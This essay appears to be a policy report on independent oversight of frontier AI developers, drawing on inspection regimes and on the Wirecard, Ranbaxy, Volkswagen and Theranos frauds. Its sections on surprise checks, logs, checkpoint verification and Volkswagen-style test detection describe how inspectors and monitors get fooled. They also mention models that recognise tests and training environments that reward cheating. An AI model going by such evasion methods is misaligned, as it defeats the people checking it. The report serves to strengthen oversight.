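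Anthropic's choice has some merit, because embedded evaluation needs a lot of people and a consulting firm can supply them faster than a small nonprofit. Anthropic has also been open about the problem. It says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that these do not exist yet. But Anthropic could have paid a firm with which it had no joint business.

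Limits on publication add to the worry. Anthropic is sorting evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is in the highest tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early, with more limited rights. The evaluator with the closest commercial ties may therefore have less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no money.

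### Evaluators that refuse the money

METR accepts no payment for assessing developers, though it uses their models free of charge. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and it turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that refusing fees makes recruitment harder, because METR competes with the developers for staff.

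David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An evaluator funded by donors who fear AI might also be tempted to sound alarmed. That risk seems smaller than the risk from accepting fees from inspected companies, provided METR has many donors and none of them can cut off its access to a model.

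Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from developers, even for evaluations, if it discloses the fact. It had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. But 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees, and another 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce is now evaluating OpenAI, whose biggest competitor is Anthropic. The donations came with no conditions, and Transluce deserves credit for making the figures public, but readers of its report on OpenAI should still know them.

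An evaluator that refuses a company's money may still not control which evidence it can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

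Developers also decide whom to invite. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries the interview, reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed that description.

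### Letting someone else choose and pay

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million when the plan was written. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

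Koivula and Tlaie take as their model the TÜV associations, which German business owners founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The choice is awkward because PIP's inspector, TÜV Rheinland, belongs to that tradition. However, the early associations pooled their members' money to inspect everyone's boilers, which is close to what Koivula and Tlaie want. In the PIP case, TÜV Rheinland was working for a single customer that could have hired another inspector.

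*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This is the closest proposal to the Gujarat reform, but it would also need someone to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

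| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who checks the inspector's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities, with EU help |
| Classification society | The shipowner | The shipowner | Flag states and the European Commission |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Technicians who repeated some measurements |
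| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody outside the two companies |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites; METR can decline | METR's donors | Nobody with a formal duty |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | AI companies, through the fund | Not settled in detail |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees | The clearinghouse |

A weakness of both proposals is that a company could stop paying if it disliked its evaluator. The clearinghouse's fees would be optional, and the fund would begin with voluntary contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. Factories in Gujarat had no such choice, because the law required them to have an audit.

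### Should the inspectors work for the government?

The older way to handle the conflict of interest is to use public inspectors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields from toys to nursing homes and found that who pays an inspector typically depends on whether it is a public agency or a private firm.

Stein and colleagues compared nine American regimes and separated three tasks: designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For aircraft, public officials take a large part in all three. For radio equipment, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government mostly supervises the firms. Public bodies tended to do more where the stakes were high, and also where a few companies dominated the market, as they do in frontier AI.

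That is why Stein and colleagues want public bodies involved in the most safety-critical AI tests. They would let private firms run tests that only involve prompting a model, and they suggest that an authority could appoint the auditor from a pool. They assume that a regime works well when its inspectors suit the risks. That is plausible, but aviation had such inspectors and the FAA still certified the 737 MAX.

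Brundage and colleagues reply that governments are too slow and cannot hire enough people who understand frontier models. The hiring point is fair, but METR also has trouble competing for these people, and Britain's AISI has recruited staff who test frontier models. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left American agencies less independent of the president, so a public inspector might avoid the developer's influence but come under the White House's.

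The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Brundage and colleagues also want public authorities to accredit and penalise private auditors. Gujarat's auditors became much more honest during the experiment while remaining private. A government that followed that example could leave most of the testing to firms like METR or Faculty. It would have to assign firms to developers, pay them from a compulsory levy, and employ enough specialists to repeat some of the tests, starting with those that need access to a model's weights.

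## Do unannounced inspections find more?

The EU made surprise inspections of medical device makers compulsory after the PIP scandal, which seems a clear precedent for AI evaluators to turn up unannounced too. People who favour surprise visits may mean that inspectors will find more faults on the day, or that companies will behave better the rest of the year, and the evidence for these two claims differs. Some critics doubt that inspection of any kind does much good.

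### Does inspection help at all?

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether inspections prevent accidents, because inspectors often go where people have recently been hurt. California's workplace safety agency, however, chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to Congress). The researchers detected no harm to jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

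This is good evidence that inspection can work, because firms were chosen for inspection at random. It is little help in judging whether surprise matters, since California's safety inspectors normally arrive without warning. A visit with two weeks' notice might have prevented just as many injuries, or far fewer.

### Does surprise reveal more faults?

Health inspectors in Las Vegas often check several restaurants on one trip to a casino, hotel or shopping mall. The first restaurant has little warning, but the others have time to hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared the same restaurants when they were inspected first and when they were inspected later in a trip, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits (penalty points) and found 31% more critical violations,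 which relate directly to food poisoning or injury.

Most of the extra violations were ones that staff can correct quickly, which suggests that even a short warning lets restaurants fix some problems before the inspector arrives. Makofske ran several tests that made other explanations unlikely, including that inspectors started with the restaurants that looked worst.

A Danish experiment seems to contradict him. For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals to take part, and 23 agreed. The researchers gave each hospital a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, so each expected an inspection in the two days before. The inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and about three months early at the other 12.

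The inspectors worked in pairs, a doctor with a nurse, and made 16,202 ratings against 113 indicators. Hospitals met the standard in 96.0% of ratings on unannounced visits and 96.5% on announced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points could be due to chance. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits were no better at detecting problems.

The results probably differ in part because the Danish hospitals had little to lose. The researchers had agreed not to publish the hospitals' findings or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. A Las Vegas restaurant has to display its grade to customers, and it has to close if its score is bad enough.

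The two results are also closer than they look. Danish hospitals failed 4.0% of the checks in surprise visits and 3.5% in announced ones, so surprise visits found about 13% more faults. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 percentage points fewer faults to 2.5 points more, and the upper end would be an increase of roughly 70%. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the effect is as large as the researchers had expected (10% instead of 5%), but it could easily have missed one the size of Makofske's.

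Part of the problem was that ratings from the same hospital resembled one another much more than the researchers had assumed. They had planned for a correlation of 0.01 and got 0.11, on a scale where 0 means ratings within a hospital are no more alike than ratings from different hospitals and 1 means they are identical. Thousands of extra ratings at the same 23 hospitals therefore added less information than they seemed to.

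Unannounced inspections probably reveal more faults when a company has something to lose and can fix or hide the faults quickly. Changing inspectors can also reveal more. Jin and Lee, who also studied restaurants, found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than an inspector returning for a second visit, probably because the newcomer paid closer attention. That is another reason to have colleagues from elsewhere check the work of embedded evaluators.

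### Does surprise improve conduct between visits?

The best evidence on this comes from Maricopa County, Arizona, which stopped unannounced inspections of some kitchens in May 2020 because of the pandemic. It began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, at a time agreed in advance. Inspectors still visited most other food businesses unannounced. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 505 businesses that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not.

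A camera can miss a dirty floor, so he first looked at five rules that staff had to show they were following with a thermometer or a chemical test strip. Those tools work as well on video as in person. Inspectors found 53% fewer breaches of these rules by video than he would have expected from the unannounced visits elsewhere. The drop disappeared once inspectors returned in person, so the kitchens had probably been correcting faults just before each call.

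On the first surprise visits after the video period, inspectors found 28% more violations of all kinds than they had averaged at the same businesses before the pandemic. Makofske concludes that standards slipped because staff no longer feared getting caught. That is plausible, but staff may also have relaxed because they knew how little a camera shows. Hospitals and nursing homes were also under unusual strain in those years, and the comparison with other food businesses may not fully account for that strain.

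Unannounced inspections don't keep everyone at their best all year, though. The Joint Commission, an accrediting body, inspects most American hospitals without notice every 18 to 36 months, for about a week each time. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied 1,984 of these hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 deaths in every 10,000 admissions. The confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be tiny.

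The improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors check, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were simply more alert while somebody was watching. If so, even inspectors who arrive unannounced see better care than usual, and it returns to normal when they leave. But all the hospitals faced surprise inspections, so the study can't show whether care would have been worse all year if they had known the dates.

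Inspectors seldom know what happens when they are away, but satellites can measure air pollution every day. Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitoring stations sample the air only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared 13 years of satellite readings around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days. The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. In counties that had recently come close to the legal limit, the gap was more than 7%. There was no gap around stations that sampled every day.

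Hardly anything else about pollution follows a six-day cycle, so this pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule. Local governments seem to have contributed. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

A later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on average when stations scheduled to run one day in three were off. It was also about 4% higher when stations meant to run daily were off, which a published calendar cannot explain because those stations have no scheduled days off. The auditors stressed that they had not shown deliberate cheating at any particular site. They recommended that the EPA give the schedule only to the agencies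 and laboratories that need it, and the EPA agreed.

### Foreign drug factories

The FDA usually inspects American drug factories without warning, but for years it gave most foreign factories notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. Its inspectors needed flights and visas, and often relied on the company for a translator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2019 that notice gave manufacturers a chance to fix problems before the inspectors saw them, and that a company's translator might not translate accurately.

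In 2014 the FDA began a pilot in India in which inspectors arrived with little or no notice and companies no longer arranged the inspectors' travel. According to the journalist Katherine Eban, the share of inspections that led to the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015. The increase may not be due to short notice alone, because the FDA had not chosen at random which factories got short notice, and it had changed the travel arrangements at the same time.

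The agency later planned new pilots in India and China. In January 2022 the GAO criticised the plans for not fully following good practice in pilot design, a flaw that would have made the results hard to interpret. That December, Congress told the FDA to carry out more unannounced foreign inspections and to evaluate what difference advance notice made.

In May 2025, before publishing such an evaluation, the FDA announced it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. The agency said it carried out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year and found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as in domestic ones, even though foreign companies often had weeks to prepare.

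Those figures are a good reason to inspect foreign factories more often, but they are weak evidence that unannounced inspections find more problems. They suggest that many factories cannot hide their problems even with notice. A fair test would compare similar factories in the same country, some inspected with notice and some without, and the announcement made no such comparison. Eban's figure is more relevant, despite its faults.

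### What surprise could mean at an AI developer

Charnock and colleagues consider random spot checks, in which a developer would know that a visit could come within an agreed period, but not on which day. They expect these to be hard to organise, because the developer might need time to vet the visitors, issue them with laptops and find staff to supervise them, and might have to pause or change a large training run. They also think developers would be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily.

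Most of these difficulties apply to people arriving from outside. Evaluators who already work on site can surprise a developer by choosing what to look at. For example, they could ask at ten in the morning for every transcript the company's coding agents produced the previous Tuesday, and expect them by noon. Nuclear inspectors already on a site can do much the same at two hours' notice.

Random samples would be particularly useful for checking training environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has 10,000 environments and 100 of them accidentally reward cheating. Evaluators who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If the developer picks the 300, or has a week to fix the ones the evaluators picked, the evaluators may find none.

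The evaluators should therefore draw the sample only after the developer has given them a complete list, or a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the list. A sample also exposes fewer secrets, because this kind of training data is mainly sensitive in bulk, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

Evaluators could choose checkpoints the same way, by naming a random date and asking for the checkpoint saved closest to it. This would prevent the developer from choosing a flattering version, but the model could still recognise the test.

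### When records make surprise unnecessary

Surprise matters in restaurant inspections partly because the evidence disappears. If the fridge has been too warm all week, a cook who knows when the inspector is coming can turn the temperature down an hour before, and the inspector won't find out. But if a sensor had recorded the temperature every minute and the cook could not alter the record, an announced inspection would find the problem too.

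AI developers can keep such records more easily than restaurants can, because their agents work on computers that can log every action. A log of which agents ran, what they did and whether a monitor checked them would let evaluators examine last month as easily as today. Charnock and colleagues accept that surprise adds little where a developer would struggle to manipulate the evidence before a review. An evaluator with good logs could also check far more ordinary days than one who made a few surprise visits a year.

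Logs can substitute for unannounced inspections only if the developer cannot edit them or stop keeping them when it suits. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American local governments skipped air monitoring when they expected bad air, and found suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

The EPA's Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, discourages gaps like these. If a plant is missing too many readings, the agency fills the gaps with the highest recent reading, as Zou explained in an interview with Resources. The plant therefore gains nothing by switching off its monitor when emissions are high, and he says that plants in the programme rarely miss readings.

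A similar rule for AI could count any hour with missing logs as unmonitored. A developer that claimed to monitor 99% of its agents' work would then have a strong reason to keep its logging system running. The rule would have to allow for genuine breakdowns, although a developer with only a few could tolerate the penalty.

Even complete logs leave out some things a visitor would notice, such as whether staff read an alert carefully or just dismiss it. Evaluators would still need to watch people at work, and the Joint Commission study suggests that staff will behave better than usual at first. An evaluator who stays for months may see more of their normal behaviour, because few people can keep that up for long.

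### Fixed testing dates

Outside evaluators usually test a model just before its release and may not test the developer's models at all for the rest of the year. These tests are more predictable than an air monitor that runs every sixth day, and the developer also chooses when they happen.

A developer can benefit from advance notice without cheating. If a safety team knows that outsiders will test the model in the last week of May, it will fix the worst problems by then and put off work on the versions that only employees use, which could already be running thousands of agents. A surprise visit to the office would help little if the evaluators could still test only the version prepared for release.

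A better remedy would be to let evaluators test any large model on days they choose, starting when the developer first saves a checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer checkpoints cheaply through an API, as they do with released models, and that the tests can run during training without delaying a release. For example, a contract could give evaluators 20 days of testing a year to use whenever they liked. The developer would then have to assume that they might test any version, and it could agree to this without letting anyone into the building.

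## Can a company hide faults from inspectors?

Logs help an evaluator only if they are true, and some companies have given inspectors false or misleading evidence for years. Boeing's staff mostly kept quiet about what they knew, but the deceptions at Wirecard, Ranbaxy, Volkswagen and, according to former employees, Theranos went further.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German card payment processor, admitted on 18 June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing from trustee accounts in Asia, and collapsed a week later. Somebody had forged all the financial documents for those accounts, and about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about ten years and repeatedly given it clean opinions.

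Much of Wirecard's reported business went through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly handled card payments for it. In 2014 these firms accounted for half its revenue. A trustee supposedly held much of the money the partners owed Wirecard, so EY needed to know whether the trustee's banks had it.

German law let EY inspect Wirecard's books and demand from its directors any evidence the audit required. EY could not order a bank in Singapore to answer a letter, but it could ask Wirecard to authorise the letter and qualify its audit opinion if Wirecard refused. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not obtained account information directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard.

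Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's special audit of Wirecard, told German members of parliament that there were "no bank documents" for the accounts for 2016 to 2018. He said KPMG's checks were "not rocket science", according to NZ Herald.

EY's failure is harder to excuse because it had been suspicious. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), written by accountants whom the German parliament appointed to read EY's working papers, describes the audit for 2016. A whistleblower had accused senior managers of fraud, and EY's forensic specialists were investigating. On 29 March 2017 EY warned the directors that it would qualify its opinions unless they quickly produced adequate evidence on more than 20 open questions. A week later it gave the group's accounts a clean opinion, after receiving mostly oral and written statements from the directors, whose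 conduct was in question. The forensic specialists had not finished their work and never carried out some planned interviews.

Some of the evidence did come from outside Wirecard. The day before EY signed, it received letters confirming two debts worth about €6.2 million, but the person who signed one of the letters also held a post at PayEasy, one of Wirecard's Asian partners. The 2018 audit had a similar weakness. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* quotes the investigators' conclusion that EY seemed to have validated the partners' revenue "only indirectly", through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. If the partner business was invented, those confirmations were not reliable evidence that it existed.

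The investigators worked under strict secrecy. They had a month, and could read the files only on EY's laptops in its Berlin office, on weekdays between 8am and 6pm, after leaving their phones at reception. They still found a great deal, because they could read the original working papers rather than rely on EY's account of them.

A member of Wirecard's Singapore legal team did much to expose the company by taking thousands of internal emails to the *Financial Times* in 2018. Germany's financial regulator responded by investigating the newspaper for market manipulation, as the accounting site Ciferi recounts. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify most of Wirecard's profits for 2016 to 2018. In June, two Philippine banks disowned the documents that supposedly proved they held Wirecard's money.

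Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found that EY's auditors had breached their professional duties in the 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. It did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

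Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, denies the criminal charges and says that others stole the proceeds of a real business. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the partner business existed (finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026)). The court has not yet ruled on who was responsible. It plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027 (Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026)).

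### Ranbaxy's test dates

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, sold many of its products in the United States. Drugmakers have to show the FDA that their pills will stay potent until their expiry date. To do this, they store samples under controlled conditions and test them at set intervals, for example after three, six and nine months.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Four of the felonies were false statements to the FDA (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Manufacturing Adulterated Drugs* (2013)). The company admitted misleading the agency about stability tests in 2006 and 2007. According to the Justice Department, it had run some tests weeks or months later than it reported, and had run others on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart.

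An FDA reviewer would have seen a believable series of test results in Ranbaxy's reports. To learn when the laboratory had really run the tests, the reviewer would have needed its original records. The FDA had the right to inspect those records at the factory, but it visited foreign factories infrequently and usually announced its visits weeks ahead.

Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy employee, gave the FDA a reason to inspect the company more closely. In 2004 his boss asked him to find out how reliable the company's data was. He concluded that Ranbaxy had invented or manipulated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. His boss presented the findings to a board committee, but the company did not report them to the FDA. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the agency that August, and its inspectors went to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant early the next year.

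Thakur later sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. He received about $48 million. Few employees can expect a payment like that, and most depend on ordinary whistleblower protection.

Ranbaxy's guilty plea covered much less than Thakur alleged. It concerned certain drugs from two factories, and the company settled the other claims without a finding of liability, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. So no court has tested the internal review behind his figure of 200 products. The plea came nearly eight years after his first message, although the FDA restricted imports and stopped reviewing some of Ranbaxy's applications well before then.

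### Volkswagen's laboratory results

The EPA could test any new car before it went on sale, and carmakers had to disclose any device that weakened a car's pollution controls. In practice, manufacturers did most of the testing. The EPA checked a few dozen cars a year that were already in use, mostly by running them on rollers in its Michigan laboratory. Those tests followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds.

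Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When the software detected a test, it switched the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

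The first of these cars were from the 2009 model year, but the EPA did not accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. More laboratory tests would probably not have helped, because each would have produced the same good result. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem.

The discovery came from outsiders who were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how cleanly European diesels ran on American roads. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable equipment as they were driven. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. The BMW generally stayed within it, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to be the cause.

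Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*) and threatened not to certify its 2016 diesels. The researchers found the discrepancy but could not have forced Volkswagen to explain it.

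### The laboratory room at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. American medical laboratories need a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. CMS inspectors, who are often state officials, can enter every part of a laboratory, read its records and interview its staff.

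In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos, describes a December 2013 inspection of the company's laboratory. Theranos used conventional machines in one part of the laboratory and its own devices in another. Managers told staff not to enter or leave the part with the company's devices during the inspection. The state inspector saw the conventional machines, found fairly minor faults and left. This account relies on former employees, and no court has ruled on it.

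Former employees also told Carreyrou about a problem with proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends laboratories samples whose correct results it knows. Laboratories must test these samples the same way they test patients' samples. The employees said Theranos had run them on conventional machines, while using its own devices for some of the same tests on patients. Theranos said it had followed the rules. If the employees were right, the proficiency testing did not check the devices that produced those patients' results.

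In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, complained to CMS. Its inspectors examined the company's laboratory in Newark, California, late that year and found serious deficiencies in five areas. They judged the problems in haematology (the study of blood) an immediate danger to patients. Only 95 of more than 17,000 American laboratories had a deficiency in that category, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*.

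Many of the faults were quite basic. The Verge reported, for example, that Theranos had not documented the calibration of a blood-testing machine or properly checked a test of how fast blood clots. Inspectors did not need to understand the company's secret technology to find these faults.

According to G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny*, CMS rejected Theranos's plans to fix its faults as not credible. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in 2016. Theranos cancelled two years of results from its own devices. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, but the charges did not include deceiving laboratory inspectors.

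### Where the evidence came from

| Company | What inspectors could see | What they checked | What they missed | How long | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | The books, and any evidence the auditor required from the directors | Mainly statements and documents from directors, partners and the trustee | €1.9 billion in trustee accounts did not exist | At least five years, according to prosecutors | An insider and the *Financial Times*, then KPMG and the banks |
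| Ranbaxy | The factories and the data behind applications | The company's reports, with occasional factory visits | The real dates of stability tests | At least two years, or longer on Thakur's account | Thakur, then FDA inspectors |
| Volkswagen | Any car, and information about its pollution controls | Results from a standard laboratory test | Software that recognised the test | About seven years | University researchers, then California's regulator |
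| Theranos | The whole laboratory, its records and its staff | The conventional machines, according to former employees | The company's own devices | About two years | Former employees and a reporter, then federal inspectors |

All these inspectors had strong formal rights, but much of their evidence came through the companies they were inspecting. Wirecard's directors vouched for Wirecard, and Ranbaxy recorded its own test dates. Theranos's managers apparently decided which room the inspector saw. Volkswagen is a weaker example because the EPA took some measurements itself, but the car's software controlled the emissions that the EPA measured.

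In each case, somebody eventually got information that the company did not control, such as a reply directly from a bank or a reading taken on the open road. Insiders were important at three of the four companies. Inspectors also learned from their complaints where to look, and at Ranbaxy and Theranos this mattered at least as much as the right to enter.

We can't tell from four scandals how often inspectors miss a deception. These scandals are famous because the companies got away with it for years, whereas an auditor who stops a fraud in its first month by insisting on a bank letter rarely makes the news. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at big American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. But the study also leaves out frauds that auditors prevented, so it probably makes auditors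 look less effective than they are.

It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. In later work the same researchers estimated the number of undiscovered frauds using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny, which exposed more of their existing frauds. The researchers concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, but it suggests that inspectors miss other frauds besides the famous ones.

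### Independent evidence about an AI developer

An evaluator of a frontier model should first confirm that the model it tested is the one people use. Brundage and colleagues would require this check from their second level of assurance upwards, done partly by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

Suppose evaluators send 1,000 borderline requests to the checkpoint the developer gave them, then send the same requests to the public product through an ordinary customer account. The checkpoint refuses 90% of them and the product refuses 70%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so something is different between the two. The cause might be innocent, since the same checkpoint can behave differently with other instructions or filters, but the developer would have to explain the gap. The customer account lets evaluators test the product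 in ordinary use, much as portable equipment let researchers test the Volkswagens on the road.

Evaluators inside the company could go further by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights in the test and live systems. This would also work for models that only employees use, which outsiders can't reach through a customer account.

Evaluators should also draw their own sample of logs and read the original entries instead of a summary. A sample can't include work that was never logged, so evaluators also need a second record that the company keeps for another purpose. If the monitoring log lists 9,000 agent sessions for one day and the computing system's usage records list 10,000, evaluators know to ask about the other 1,000.

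Brundage and colleagues propose a larger version of this check, in which auditors account for a developer's computing power to see whether the developer has important systems they have not examined. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which could send the developer's usage figures directly to the evaluator. That would be close to the bank confirmation EY needed. The figures would be less independent where the cloud company is also a large investor in the developer, as Microsoft is in OpenAI and Amazon is in Anthropic.

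It would also help if evaluators reran a random sample of the developer's own safety tests on the same checkpoint to check the reported results. Ranbaxy's reports looked plausible on paper, and an AI developer's might too.

Records still won't answer everything, and staff may know which records are unreliable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to learn who wrote important documents and what incentives the writers had. Interviews are the obvious way to learn this, but they need to be private. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, employees the company had not chosen for interviews could not discuss a serious concern with the evaluators without OpenAI finding out.

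An employee interviewed in private may be mistaken or have a grudge. Evaluators should treat what they hear as a reason to look at particular records, as the FDA did with Thakur's complaint, and not as proof.

### Has an AI developer deceived an evaluator?

Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier AI developer deliberately deceived an outside safety evaluator. METR found gaps in the data OpenAI gave it after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI supplied fuller records when METR pointed out the gaps, and METR did not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything.

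The closest known case involves a popularity ranking. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. That version came second, but users soon noticed that it behaved differently from the one Meta had released, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit people's preferences.

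Meta's announcement had described the ranked model as an "experimental chat version", so this case does not prove deception. But anyone who saw only the ranking would have been misled about the model they could download. People discovered the difference within days because they could try both.

No developer has been proven to have deceived safety evaluators, but this is only weak evidence of honesty because few evaluators have had much chance to detect deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. Even the best assessments reached only the lowest level of assurance on their scale, at which auditors cannot detect intentional concealment. No outside evaluator had worked inside a frontier developer before March 2026.
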